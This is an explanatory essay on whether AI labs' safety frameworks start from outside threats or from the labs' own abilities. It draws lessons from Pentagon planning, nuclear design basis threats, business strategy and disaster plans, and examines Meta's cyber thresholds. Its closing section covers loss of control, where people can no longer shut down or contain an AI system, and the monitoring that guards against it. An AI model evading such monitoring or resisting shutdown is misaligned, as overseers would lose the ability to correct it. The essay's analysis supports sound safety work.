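# Whether AI labs' safety plans start from outside threats or from the labs' own abilities

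## What a lab safety framework is and two ways to derive one

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out which severe risks from its models it tracks, at what point it will treat a model as dangerous, and what it will do then. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. All four cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, and focus mainly on harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic damage.

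A company can derive the thresholds and safeguards in such a document from the attackers, rival developers and defences outside it, or from what its own staff know how to measure, build and pay for. The difference matters most when the company turns out to be wrong, because a plan that began with an attacker contains a claim about that attacker that somebody can check.

### The parts of a framework

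METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published as of December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and it introduced the idea of such policies. The frameworks differ considerably, but most share the same parts.

One part of a lab safety framework is a list of risks. METR found that most lists include help with making biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some developers add a model's ability to copy itself between servers or to manipulate people on a large scale. Each risk should have a threat model that describes who or what could cause the harm, the steps involved, and the obstacles.

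A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets one at the point where a model enables a person "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift must be measured against a baseline, the situation used for comparison. A novice with a chatbot seems far more dangerous when compared with a novice who has only a library than with one who has another company's chatbot. If the baseline includes the other models and tools on the market, the comparison measures marginal risk, which is the risk that this one model adds.

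Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. They may score it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, or run trials in which novices attempt something with and without the model's help. They can also have the model attack a practice target. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates cyber risk partly from results on one such target, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack.

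Safeguards, called "mitigations" in many of the documents, are measures that lower the risk. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask of it, limit who gets access, or guard the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, defines security levels for protecting weights by the class of attacker each level should stop.

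The remaining part is a set of decision rules. Of METR's twelve companies, nine had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. Some developers now want to base such decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that AI developers have yet to reach.

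### How the documents arose

Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023, and a week later METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in a post. The British government was pressing for something similar that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, promised to publish a framework before the next summit in early 2025, and four more joined later. More than half of the frameworks published or in preparation by late 2025 date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with new or fuller frameworks. They found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged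 Mistral to publish a full one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Starting from the river or from the bricks

Suppose a town wants a flood wall. Its engineer can look up how high the river has risen in the past century, add a margin, and decide that the wall should be four metres high before she counts any bricks. If the town can afford only three metres, she can tell the residents that the wall is a metre short. Or she can start with the available bricks and masons, find that there are enough for three metres, and build that. The wall is the same and may hold for decades, but she hasn't considered how high the river rises, so she can't tell anyone how much danger remains.

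In the first method, outside-in derivation, a company sets a threshold or safeguard by first asking what attackers, rivals and defenders outside the company can and will do. These make up the threat environment, which includes the people, organisations and AI systems that could cause harm, their aims, skills and tools, and the defences they would meet. In the second, inside-out derivation, the company first asks what it can measure, build, staff or afford. Planners in defence, nuclear security and business have long had to make this choice. Nuclear authorities use the term "design basis threat" for the official description of the attacker a site must be able to defeat.

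Both methods are defensible. River records may be short, or the climate may have changed since the clerks wrote them, and a town that insists on a four-metre wall it cannot pay for may end up with no wall. Starting from the bricks at least produces something the town can build. AI safety planning involves the same trade-off, because there is almost no record of past catastrophes to plan from, and a safety commitment does not protect anyone if no company can meet it.

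### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is ambiguous here because it can refer to the model or the company. A model has a capability if it can, for example, find flaws in software without human help. A company has a capability if it can run a reliable test for that skill or keep foreign spies away from the weights. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) compares the model's capabilities with the company's by defining such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic promises to pause whenever "our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, where both the capability and the ability are Anthropic's.

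A capability threshold always concerns the model, but a company can arrive at the same threshold by starting from an outside threat or from its own abilities. A framework full of capability thresholds therefore does not necessarily start from the lab's abilities. METR's 2023 post starts from a threat, using bioweapons as its example. It observes that someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today, so scarce expertise is part of what limits the danger. A model that can walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols removes that barrier, so the threshold belongs at the point where a model can do this. The same scenario determines the safeguards, which must prevent users from getting this help from the model and malicious actors from stealing the weights to get it.

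Suppose a company already has a benchmark of laboratory questions. Its current model scores 40 percent, human experts score 60, and the company writes 60 into its framework as the danger threshold. That figure might be sensible, but the company took it from the test without having to ask how many people want such a weapon or what else stops them. METR observed that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers do. We would expect this if their thresholds began with a test, though a company can also study an attacker first and choose the benchmark afterwards.

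The wording of a threshold is a separate matter again. Anterola and colleagues distinguish outcome-based thresholds, which a model crosses when it would add a certain amount of harm in the world, from capability-based ones, which it crosses when it can do a certain thing. They try to translate the second kind into the first. For each type of attack they estimate the harm to expect in a year as

expected harm = N × P × h

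where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The risk due to AI is the figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all types of attack. With invented numbers, a thousand attempts a year with a 1 percent chance of success and $10 million of damage each come to $100 million. If a model raises the chance of success to 3 percent, the total becomes $300 million, and the model has added $200 million. A company that had fixed the most added harm it would accept could work back from there to the level of skill, and finally to the test score, at which a model becomes too dangerous to release as it is.

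This is outside-in derivation written as algebra, and it requires estimates of how many people attack, how well defenders resist and how much damage a successful attack does. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could tie the total to published estimates of worldwide damage, which they put at roughly $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they describe the finer inputs as their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. A developer without that evidence has a fair reason to rely on what it can test. Even a threshold based on a perfect threat model is of little use if no test can show whether an AI model has crossed it, and the companies at Seoul agreed, in the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that it should be possible to assess this.

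### Five questions to put to a framework

One document can mix both methods, so a single label for all of it would be misleading. Five narrower questions help trace which method each part came from.

1. Where does the list of risks come from? A company working from the outside in begins with the ways in which people or AI systems could do great harm, and asks where its model would change the odds. Working from the inside out, it begins with the hazards its staff already test for or its customers already worry about. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. The list suits its customers, but it might also reflect a judgement that Cohere's models add little to worse dangers, so the reason the company gives matters as much as the list.

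2. Which actors does the company name, and against what baseline? "Malicious actors" could be anyone. Microsoft distinguishes an expert with a doctorate from a person with a general scientific education, and an outsider can at least ask how many such people there are and what they can do already. The baseline might be a world without AI, the tools of some past year, or everything on the market today, and a change of baseline can move a model from one side of a threshold to the other.

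3. What fixes the level of the threshold? It could be the point at which a named attacker would probably succeed, or a limit on the harm that society will bear. It could also be the highest score on the best test available, or a level comfortably above the company's present model.

4. Is the safeguard as strong as the danger requires, or as strong as the company can manage? When the company has ample means the two come to the same thing, so the cases to look for are those where the necessary protection is out of reach. METR met this problem in 2023. Some capabilities, it wrote, would require protective measures "very far from what can be achieved today", and it suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause. A developer reasoning from its own means would promise its best effort and carry on.

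5. What outside event would force a revision? Candidates include a new kind of attack, the theft of a rival's model, or a vaccine that makes a particular pathogen less dangerous. Many revisions have internal triggers instead. G42, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, promises to define a more advanced threshold once one of its models has reached an existing one. The triggers can also arrive together. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework both to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and to the fact that OpenAI's own model Astra had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

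### What the published text can and cannot reveal

The five questions apply only to the reasoning a company has published. Readers can see which attackers the company names, which baseline it uses and what reasons it gives, but not the order in which its staff worked these out. One team might choose a threshold because it already has a test, then write the threat model afterwards. Another might spend months studying attackers with a government's help but publish only the test, for fear that attackers would use the rest as a manual. The two teams' published documents could look much alike.

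At Seoul the companies promised to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds. The same text allows them to withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Two years later Anterola and colleagues judged that companies had produced their thresholds ad hoc and "with limited justification", and that they often relied on in-house tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* had already noted that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world effects. Because companies may legitimately withhold so much, a missing explanation is weak evidence that a company did no analysis, but without an explanation outsiders cannot check the threshold.

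Comparing successive versions of a framework is often more informative than reading any single one, because a company that changes a rule tends to say why. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That reason concerns what a team can do well in the time it has. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason based on an outside threat. Both explanations are the company's own, and outsiders cannot know what else it considered.

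The late tests also show that a lab's conduct can differ from its written framework, though the difference in this case was trivial and became public because Anthropic reported it. The Future of Life Institute takes a harsher view of the industry. In its 2026 index, it contrasts the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

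## How defence, nuclear and business planners have handled the same choice

AI safety frameworks are too recent to show which starting point protects people better. Armed forces, nuclear regulators and company strategists have left much fuller records of making the same choice. In one American case, auditors could compare the attacker that a nuclear regulator's analysts first described with the one that power plants eventually had to prepare for.

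### Defence: who the enemy is, or how an enemy might fight

In threat-based planning, a defence ministry picks a likely enemy, writes a scenario for a war against it and works out what forces it would need to win. The Pentagon did this with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the 1990s it planned for two regional wars at about the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. A senior official quoted in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*, an article from the American military's news service DVIDS, called this "scenario-based, threat-based planning" and thought it was no longer useful. The method gives a definite answer to how much is enough, because planners can add up the divisions, ships and aircraft that the two wars would take, but the answer's value depends on whether they chose the right wars.

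In the foreword to the Department of Defense's 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the shift from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model a central objective. The department thought it could not know which country or group would threaten the United States decades ahead, but that it could anticipate the means, such as terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and efforts to keep American forces out of a region. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War*, the Pentagon had spent the seven months before the attacks of 11 September on the review, and sent it to Congress on 30 September. The attacks fitted Rumsfeld's argument better than they fitted a plan for two regional wars, though his planners had not foreseen them either. The change was also less abrupt than the announcement suggests, since the US Army War College's Strategic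 Studies Institute dates the move away from threat-based methods to the early 1990s.

Despite its name, capabilities-based planning starts from outside threats, because the capabilities it considers first are the enemy's. The Department of Defense wanted planners to ask "how an adversary might fight" before asking who the adversary was or where the war would be. A navy using this method would start with what it needs to operate against any enemy with sea mines and shore-based missiles, rather than with what its shipyards can deliver. The department's wording can be confusing, though, because within a few lines it moves from the enemy's capabilities to those American forces will need, and then to opportunities in remote sensing and long-range precision strike, where the United States was already strong. A planner could cite that last passage to support buying whatever American industry makes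 best.

Paul K. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), written at RAND for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, worked out how the Pentagon could do this kind of analysis. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) quotes his definition of capabilities-based planning, in which planners look for capabilities that suit "a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances" within "an economic framework that necessitates choice". Money governs the choice among ways of meeting the challenges, but not which challenges exist.

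Davis mainly wanted to replace the point scenario, a single war with every detail fixed. If planners assume ten days' warning and a friendly port, they might design a force that wins under those conditions but loses with three days' warning and no port. They wouldn't know this, because they never examined the second case. Davis wanted analysts to vary the warning time, the enemy's numbers and the help from allies across many cases, find the conditions in which the force fails, and then compare different packages of forces at the same cost. The National Academies committee agreed that the older analysis had suffered more from its single scenarios than from its use of threats. If that is right, planners could have fixed the main problem by varying the details while still planning against named enemies.

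Critics thought the Pentagon had given up too much. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an opinion essay, calls the approach "intellectually lazy" because planners no longer had to study a real opponent and the particular problems of fighting it. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, turned back towards "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*. Those limitations matter in practice because a real adversary's budget, geography and aims limit what the defender must buy. With an unnamed adversary who might do anything technically possible, there is no such limit, and planners can lengthen or shorten the list of capabilities to counter to suit the money available.

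Assumptions about real enemies never quite disappeared. By the reviews of 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010), planners assumed that no future adversary was likely to meet American conventional forces head-on. That assumption depends on what enemies know and how they choose. Neither side in the dispute could prove its case by results, because no country can fight the same war under both planning systems.

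### Nuclear security: an official attacker

A nuclear power station cannot prepare for every conceivable attack, and its owner has no intelligence service, so governments describe an attacker for it to plan against. The International Atomic Energy Agency's non-binding 2021 guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how governments should do this.

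A government begins with a threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about anyone who might attack or steal from a nuclear site. For each potential attacker, they consider at least twenty attributes, including motive, numbers, weapons, computer skills, funding, willingness to die and help from employees inside. The IAEA also wants them to consider credible abilities nobody has yet demonstrated, because a security system designed only for known threats might fail against later ones.

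The authorities then turn this assessment into a design basis threat. They screen out attackers who lack the ability to cause unacceptable radiological harm, or who have neither the motive nor the intention, and they record their reasons. They may not exclude an attacker on the ground that a site's existing defences would stop him. If they did, the design basis threat would not require those defences, and the operator could later remove them. The authorities group the remaining attackers into types. Each type must be a believable combination of traits rather than a collection of the most extreme features of every known group.

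Officials consider policy only after analysts have described the attacker. They may raise the attacker's assumed strength to allow for poor intelligence or for threats that will grow over a plant's lifetime. They may also lower it after weighing the plant's benefit to society and the harm from an attack against the cost of protection. They then adapt the result to the location and design of particular sites, hear comments from those affected, and settle the text. An outside-in method can therefore openly take cost into account. Because officials weigh cost only at this stage, anyone who has both documents can see how far it has changed the requirement.

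The government also takes the main responsibility for threats above a level it sets, such as an attack by an army. It covers these in its own contingency plan, and the operator assists. For threats below that level, the operator works out scenarios for its own site, including the routes an attacker might take, the time he would need at each barrier and the chance that sensors would detect him. It designs its security to defeat those scenarios and may have to submit the plan to the regulator for approval. The authorities might review the threat every 12 to 18 months, and they should also review it after any event, at home or abroad, that significantly changes it.

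The IAEA advises states to consider a design basis threat, even for less dangerous material, when information is too scarce or uncertain for a confident assessment. A design basis threat is a planning assumption and does not have to be a forecast. So a developer that lacks the evidence to put numbers on a risk, as Anterola and colleagues did for biological weapons, could still state which attacker it is preparing for.

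The United States has used the method since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, keeps two design basis threats, one for sabotage and one for theft of material that could be used in a weapon. It added a vehicle bomb to the sabotage threat after the World Trade Center bombing and a car's intrusion into a nuclear site, both in 1993, and revised that threat again in April 2003 in response to September 11. A 1967 rule separates the operator's job from the state's by excusing plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Its drafters had in mind a Cuban attack on reactors in Florida, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

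### When the cost of defence shaped the attacker

The details of the 2003 revision are secret, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, saw them. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) traces how the threat changed from draft to draft and calls the process "generally logical and well defined". The NRC's threat staff had examined whether terrorists had used a given weapon or tactic, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. But in January 2003 the same staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry and asked what a private guard force could reasonably handle and what it would cost. They received the answers while they were still analysing the intelligence. The NRC said it had done both at once to save time.

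| Part of the threat | What the NRC's staff first proposed | Industry's objection | Outcome in April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | None that GAO reports | Commissioners agreed |
| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb than in the final version | Rare at that size, likely to attract police notice, and some sites lack the land to keep it at a distance | Staff cut it to the size industry suggested; commissioners agreed |
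| Weapons | A longer list | One would make existing shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million a site at first | Staff dropped several, commissioners dropped two more |
| Violent insider | Included | $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | Set by the trade-off between load and speed | None that GAO reports | Commissioners reduced it |

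GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had changed the threat to match what industry thought plants could reasonably defend against, instead of relying on its own analysis of terrorists. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the defences were. GAO did not establish that industry had dictated the changes. Danielle Brian of POGO, a watchdog group that had criticised the NRC for years, said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the audit detailed "inappropriate influence", a stronger claim than the auditors made.

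Still, some of the evidence goes beyond appearance. GAO noted that the staff had made changes industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence to define the threat to comparable sites of its own, and it included weapons that the NRC left out. Both explanations remain possible for the vehicle bomb, since terrorists had seldom used bombs of the larger size. The commissioners' removal of two other weapons is harder to explain that way. The threat staff had wanted to keep both, even after hearing from industry. Authorities had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner classed them as weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the data showed a growing possibility of their use but asked whether private guards could reasonably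 be expected to face them.

GAO agreed that commissioners may consider such factors, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for what counts as reasonable. Nobody could therefore tell how much cost had influenced their decision, or whether they had counted on help from the police. Officials answered that criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. The lack of criteria mattered in practice because plants had designed their security around the official threat description, and GAO warned that their ability to cope with a real attack depended on how closely the attack resembled it.

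GAO later recorded both of its recommendations on the threat as implemented. The NRC assigned other branches to collect industry's views, and the threat staff would make an initial assessment before hearing them. On the missing criteria, GAO cited a 2007 rule in which the NRC clarified that the "enemy" exemption concerns attacks that typically only foreign armed forces could carry out. The rule gives plants a rough idea of which attacks the exemption covers, but it doesn't include the list of factors and weights that GAO had asked for.

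### Testing the plan with a mock attack

The American system also tests security plans in practice through "force-on-force" exercises, in which a trained team with the numbers, weapons and tactics of the design basis threat tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, and in 2005 Congress required them to follow a three-year cycle, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

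GAO staff watched three such inspections at two sites. One site had impressive-looking security, with cameras, concrete barriers and bullet-resistant guard posts. In all three exercises there, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area. In two they reached their targets, although the result was uncertain because it was unclear who had "shot" whom. The owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million in the following six months, and the site passed a repeat inspection. The exercises also had weaknesses. During a safety walk before one of them, an employee made gestures that might have revealed to the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. Attacks also tended to begin soon after the start of the agreed period, so guards could guess when to be ready.

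The NRC is now handing much of this work to the plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Plants will then conduct one exercise while the NRC observes, though NRC staff had recommended two. The NRC will still choose the target, but inspectors will stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that plants know their own buildings best and will make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the resources for the new inspection programme at about half the old level.

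In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed larger changes. It would keep the design basis threat but give plants more freedom in how they meet it. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and let a plant apply to rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. A plant would be exempt from most of the main physical-security rule if its design alone kept any release below a set radiation dose, whatever the attacker in the design basis threat did. The agency expects net savings between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate.

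Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), says the proposal's aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends it in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, saying the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". Nieh has a point in principle, because a requirement to stop a defined attacker by any means that works is closer to starting from the outside threat than a requirement to have ten guards. But if a plant can choose its own number of guards, a demanding test is needed to show that the number is enough, and the commissioners had voted two months earlier to let plants run the test themselves. Protection can therefore weaken even if the official definition of the attacker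 stays the same.

### Business: start from the market or from the firm

Companies face a version of this choice when they decide where to compete. In *Competitive Strategy* (1980), Michael Porter of Harvard Business School told managers to start by studying their industry's existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitute products and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers, and then choose a position that these forces are least likely to erode. Strategists call this positioning. In *A Resource-Based View of the Firm* (1984), Birger Wernerfelt started instead with what a firm already has, such as its brand, machinery, skilled staff and in-house technology, and then looked for markets where those resources would be profitable.

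Jay Barney set out the standard test for the resource-based view in *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991). A resource brings a lasting advantage if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without a ready substitute. Five years earlier, Barney had made perhaps the best case for looking inward. Competitors can all read the same industry reports, and their bids drive up the price of whatever looks attractive in them, but a firm may know things about its own skills that nobody else does. A manager still has to look at customers and rivals to tell whether a resource is valuable, so the resource-based view also requires looking outward.

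George Day and Christine Moorman argue the opposite in *Strategy from the Outside In* (2010). They say that managers who start with what the firm does well end up selling what suits the firm, and that they should start with what customers value and how that is changing. The outsiders in their book are customers, whereas a safety planner has to think about attackers and about victims who may never have heard of the company. An AI developer could follow Day and Moorman's advice, give its users exactly what they want, and still have no idea who might misuse its model.

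Researchers have estimated how much of the variation in business units' return on assets comes from the industry, the parent company, the unit itself, the year and chance. Richard Rumelt, in *How Much Does Industry Matter?* (1991), used data on American manufacturers from 1974 to 1977. Lasting differences between industries accounted for about 8 percent of the variation, and those between business units within the same industry for about 46 percent. Anita McGahan and Porter replied with *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (1997), which covers 1981 to 1994 and extends well beyond manufacturing. They attributed 19 percent to industry, 32 percent to the business unit, 4 percent to the parent and 2 percent to the year. Industry mattered less in manufacturing than in services or transport, which partly explains the gap between the two studies.

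Neither study observed how managers had planned, so these figures don't show that starting from the firm's own strengths works better. A business might owe its advantage to years of close attention to its customers, and that advantage would still count as a business-unit effect. The figures apply even less well to safety. Thousands of businesses report profits every year, so researchers can average over successes and failures, but catastrophes are too rare for that. An AI catastrophe would also mainly hurt people outside the company, whereas owners bear most of the loss when a business strategy fails.

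A firm can also choose markets that suit its strengths, while a defender can't choose where it is attacked, and attackers look for the weakest point. Even excellent chatbot filters don't protect a developer against a thief who copies the model weights. Profit also depends on doing better than competitors, but the best safeguard in the industry may still be too weak to stop attackers.

### Scenarios that change minds and plans that only reassure

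Planners at the oil company Shell tried to plan from outside conditions without predicting a single future. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* and *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*. Shell and its competitors were used to steady growth in oil supply and demand. Wack's team studied the interests of the exporting countries and noticed that some, above all Saudi Arabia, had enormous reserves but no good use for much more income, and so had reason to leave oil in the ground. The team presented its scenarios to Shell's managers before the price shock of October 1973, and Wack believed the scenarios helped the company respond faster.

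Wack separated what was still uncertain from what events had already settled. He compared the settled part to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who has seen the rain knows that the cities downstream will flood some days later. His first scenarios did not make this distinction. They only combined obvious uncertainties, such as a high or low oil price, and gave managers nothing to act on. The later ones showed managers that their comfortable forecast depended on several unlikely pieces of luck happening at once. This is Wack's own account of an exercise he ran at one company, published twelve years after the event, and teams whose scenarios did not come true have had less reason to publish theirs.

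In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for large oil spills, an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island and civil defence in a nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents". The planners had no experience of success on anything like that scale, so they relied on comparisons with more familiar events. They treated a vast spill as a larger version of the small ones crews knew how to clean up, and the evacuation of whole cities before a nuclear war as something like an evacuation before a hurricane. These comparisons gave them numbers that made the plans look ready for use. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had plans for a very large spill there, but its crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

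Clarke thinks many of the planners believed in their plans, and he does not accuse them of lying. He argues that such documents persuade the public, regulators and the organisation itself that somebody has the danger under control. One objection is that he chose plans that had failed or that nobody could test. Another is that even a poor plan may lead people to buy equipment and exchange telephone numbers. It is also hard to identify a fantasy document before the disaster. But his cases show that starting from an outside threat is not enough. The civil defence planners had a very specific enemy in mind but no evidence that their response would work.

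### Tests for an AI framework

These histories suggest some checks that an AI company's framework could pass or fail. The first is whether the company described the threat before considering what it could afford. GAO could criticise the NRC only because the threat staff had left drafts from before the cost discussions. An AI company could keep a similar record by having one group describe the attacker and another say what the company can afford, then publishing as much of both as is safe. Readers could then see any shortfall. If the company publishes only a threshold and a matching safeguard, readers cannot tell whether it understated the threat to fit the safeguard.

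The IAEA's rule about existing defences applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer that calls a model low-risk because its filters block harmful requests has included the safeguard in its threat assessment. It may later weaken the filters or release the model's weights because of a low risk rating that depended on those filters. Under a framework that follows the nuclear rule, the developer would first state what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards were removed.

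A company may be right that it cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and it can use RAND's ranking of attackers on AI labs to state exactly where its protection stops. In the nuclear system, the government takes over at that point. An AI company that declares such attackers out of scope leaves a gap unless it can name a government agency or other body that has agreed to defend against them.

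Davis's objection to point scenarios applies to thresholds that depend on a single story, such as one novice with one pathogen and one chatbot. A company could instead vary the novice's training, other tools and number of attempts, and report the conditions under which its safeguard fails. This also works for a developer that does not know who its attackers will be, since it can describe their methods without naming them. Gates's complaint applies if the company tries to list everything a malicious user might conceivably do, because such a list gives it no way to decide how much protection is enough.

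Finally, a framework should expose the company to tests it might fail. The closest equivalent to a mock attack is an outside team that tries to get dangerous help from the model, or to steal its weights, with roughly the skills and resources of the attacker in the threat model. It matters who picks the target, how much warning the defenders get and whether anyone records a failure as a failure. Where no realistic test is possible, Clarke's cases suggest asking what the company's confidence is based on. If it is based on stopping ordinary misuse, such as spam or crude malware, the company needs a reason to think the same measures will stop a much rarer and more capable attacker.

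## Meta's framework: starting from catastrophic outcomes

On paper, Meta starts from outside threats. The second and current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, begins with a list of disasters the company wants to prevent. Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, then work out how each disaster might come about, which abilities a model would need to help cause it, and how to test for them. Meta calls this an "outcomes-led approach". It expects thresholds built this way to last, because the disasters worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of AI models.

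Of the eight outcomes on the list, three involve cyberattacks or large-scale fraud, three involve chemical or biological weapons, and two involve people losing control of AI systems. Meta describes twelve threat scenarios that could lead to these outcomes.

### One cyber scenario from start to finish

Meta's Cyber 2 outcome is mass casualties or significant financial loss from automated attacks on "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about. In the matching scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need, on average, a month or more to find. It does so for much less money or time than anyone could manage without frontier AI. To contribute to this outcome, a model would need to reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

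Meta tests for this in two stages. It first gives the model "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. The score is the chance that the model solves a puzzle at least once in ten tries. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and does no further testing for this scenario. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and delays deployment until harder tests are complete.

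In the harder tests, the model works on full-size software. The "high" rating stands if Meta obtains working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program, meaning one where an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Meta may then deploy the model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Most of these steps follow from the scenario. A model that fails simple puzzles is unlikely to break into well-known software, so the puzzles are a reasonable way to screen out weak models. The final test, however, leaves out the month of expert work. It counts any critical flaw, even one a human team could find in an afternoon, so it is more cautious than the scenario.

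Meta does not explain the 75 percent threshold, which is less demanding than it looks. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, a model would reach the threshold when 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, which makes p about 13 percent. A model that solved each puzzle about once in eight tries would therefore go on to the harder tests. This errs on the side of safety, but the threshold is based on the test rather than on anything known about attackers.

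### Which risks qualify

Meta includes a risk only if it passes four tests, and OpenAI uses a similar set.

- Plausible: Meta can trace a chain of causes leading to the outcome, and can define at least one scenario along the chain that it is possible to simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: without general-purpose AI, existing tools would not allow the outcome at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost.
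- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm arrives at once, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The plausibility test combines whether a chain of causes exists, which is a fact about the world, with whether anyone can simulate part of it, which depends on the state of testing. Meta is open about this and says it wants an "implementable" framework. But a real danger can stay off the list until somebody invents a test for it.

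This limit matters most for loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta thinks many of the resulting harms are impossible to foresee, so it asks which controls would have to fail first. Through threat modelling, it found that many routes to disaster involve the failure of the same few controls. It chose two of these, the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor the model while it runs.

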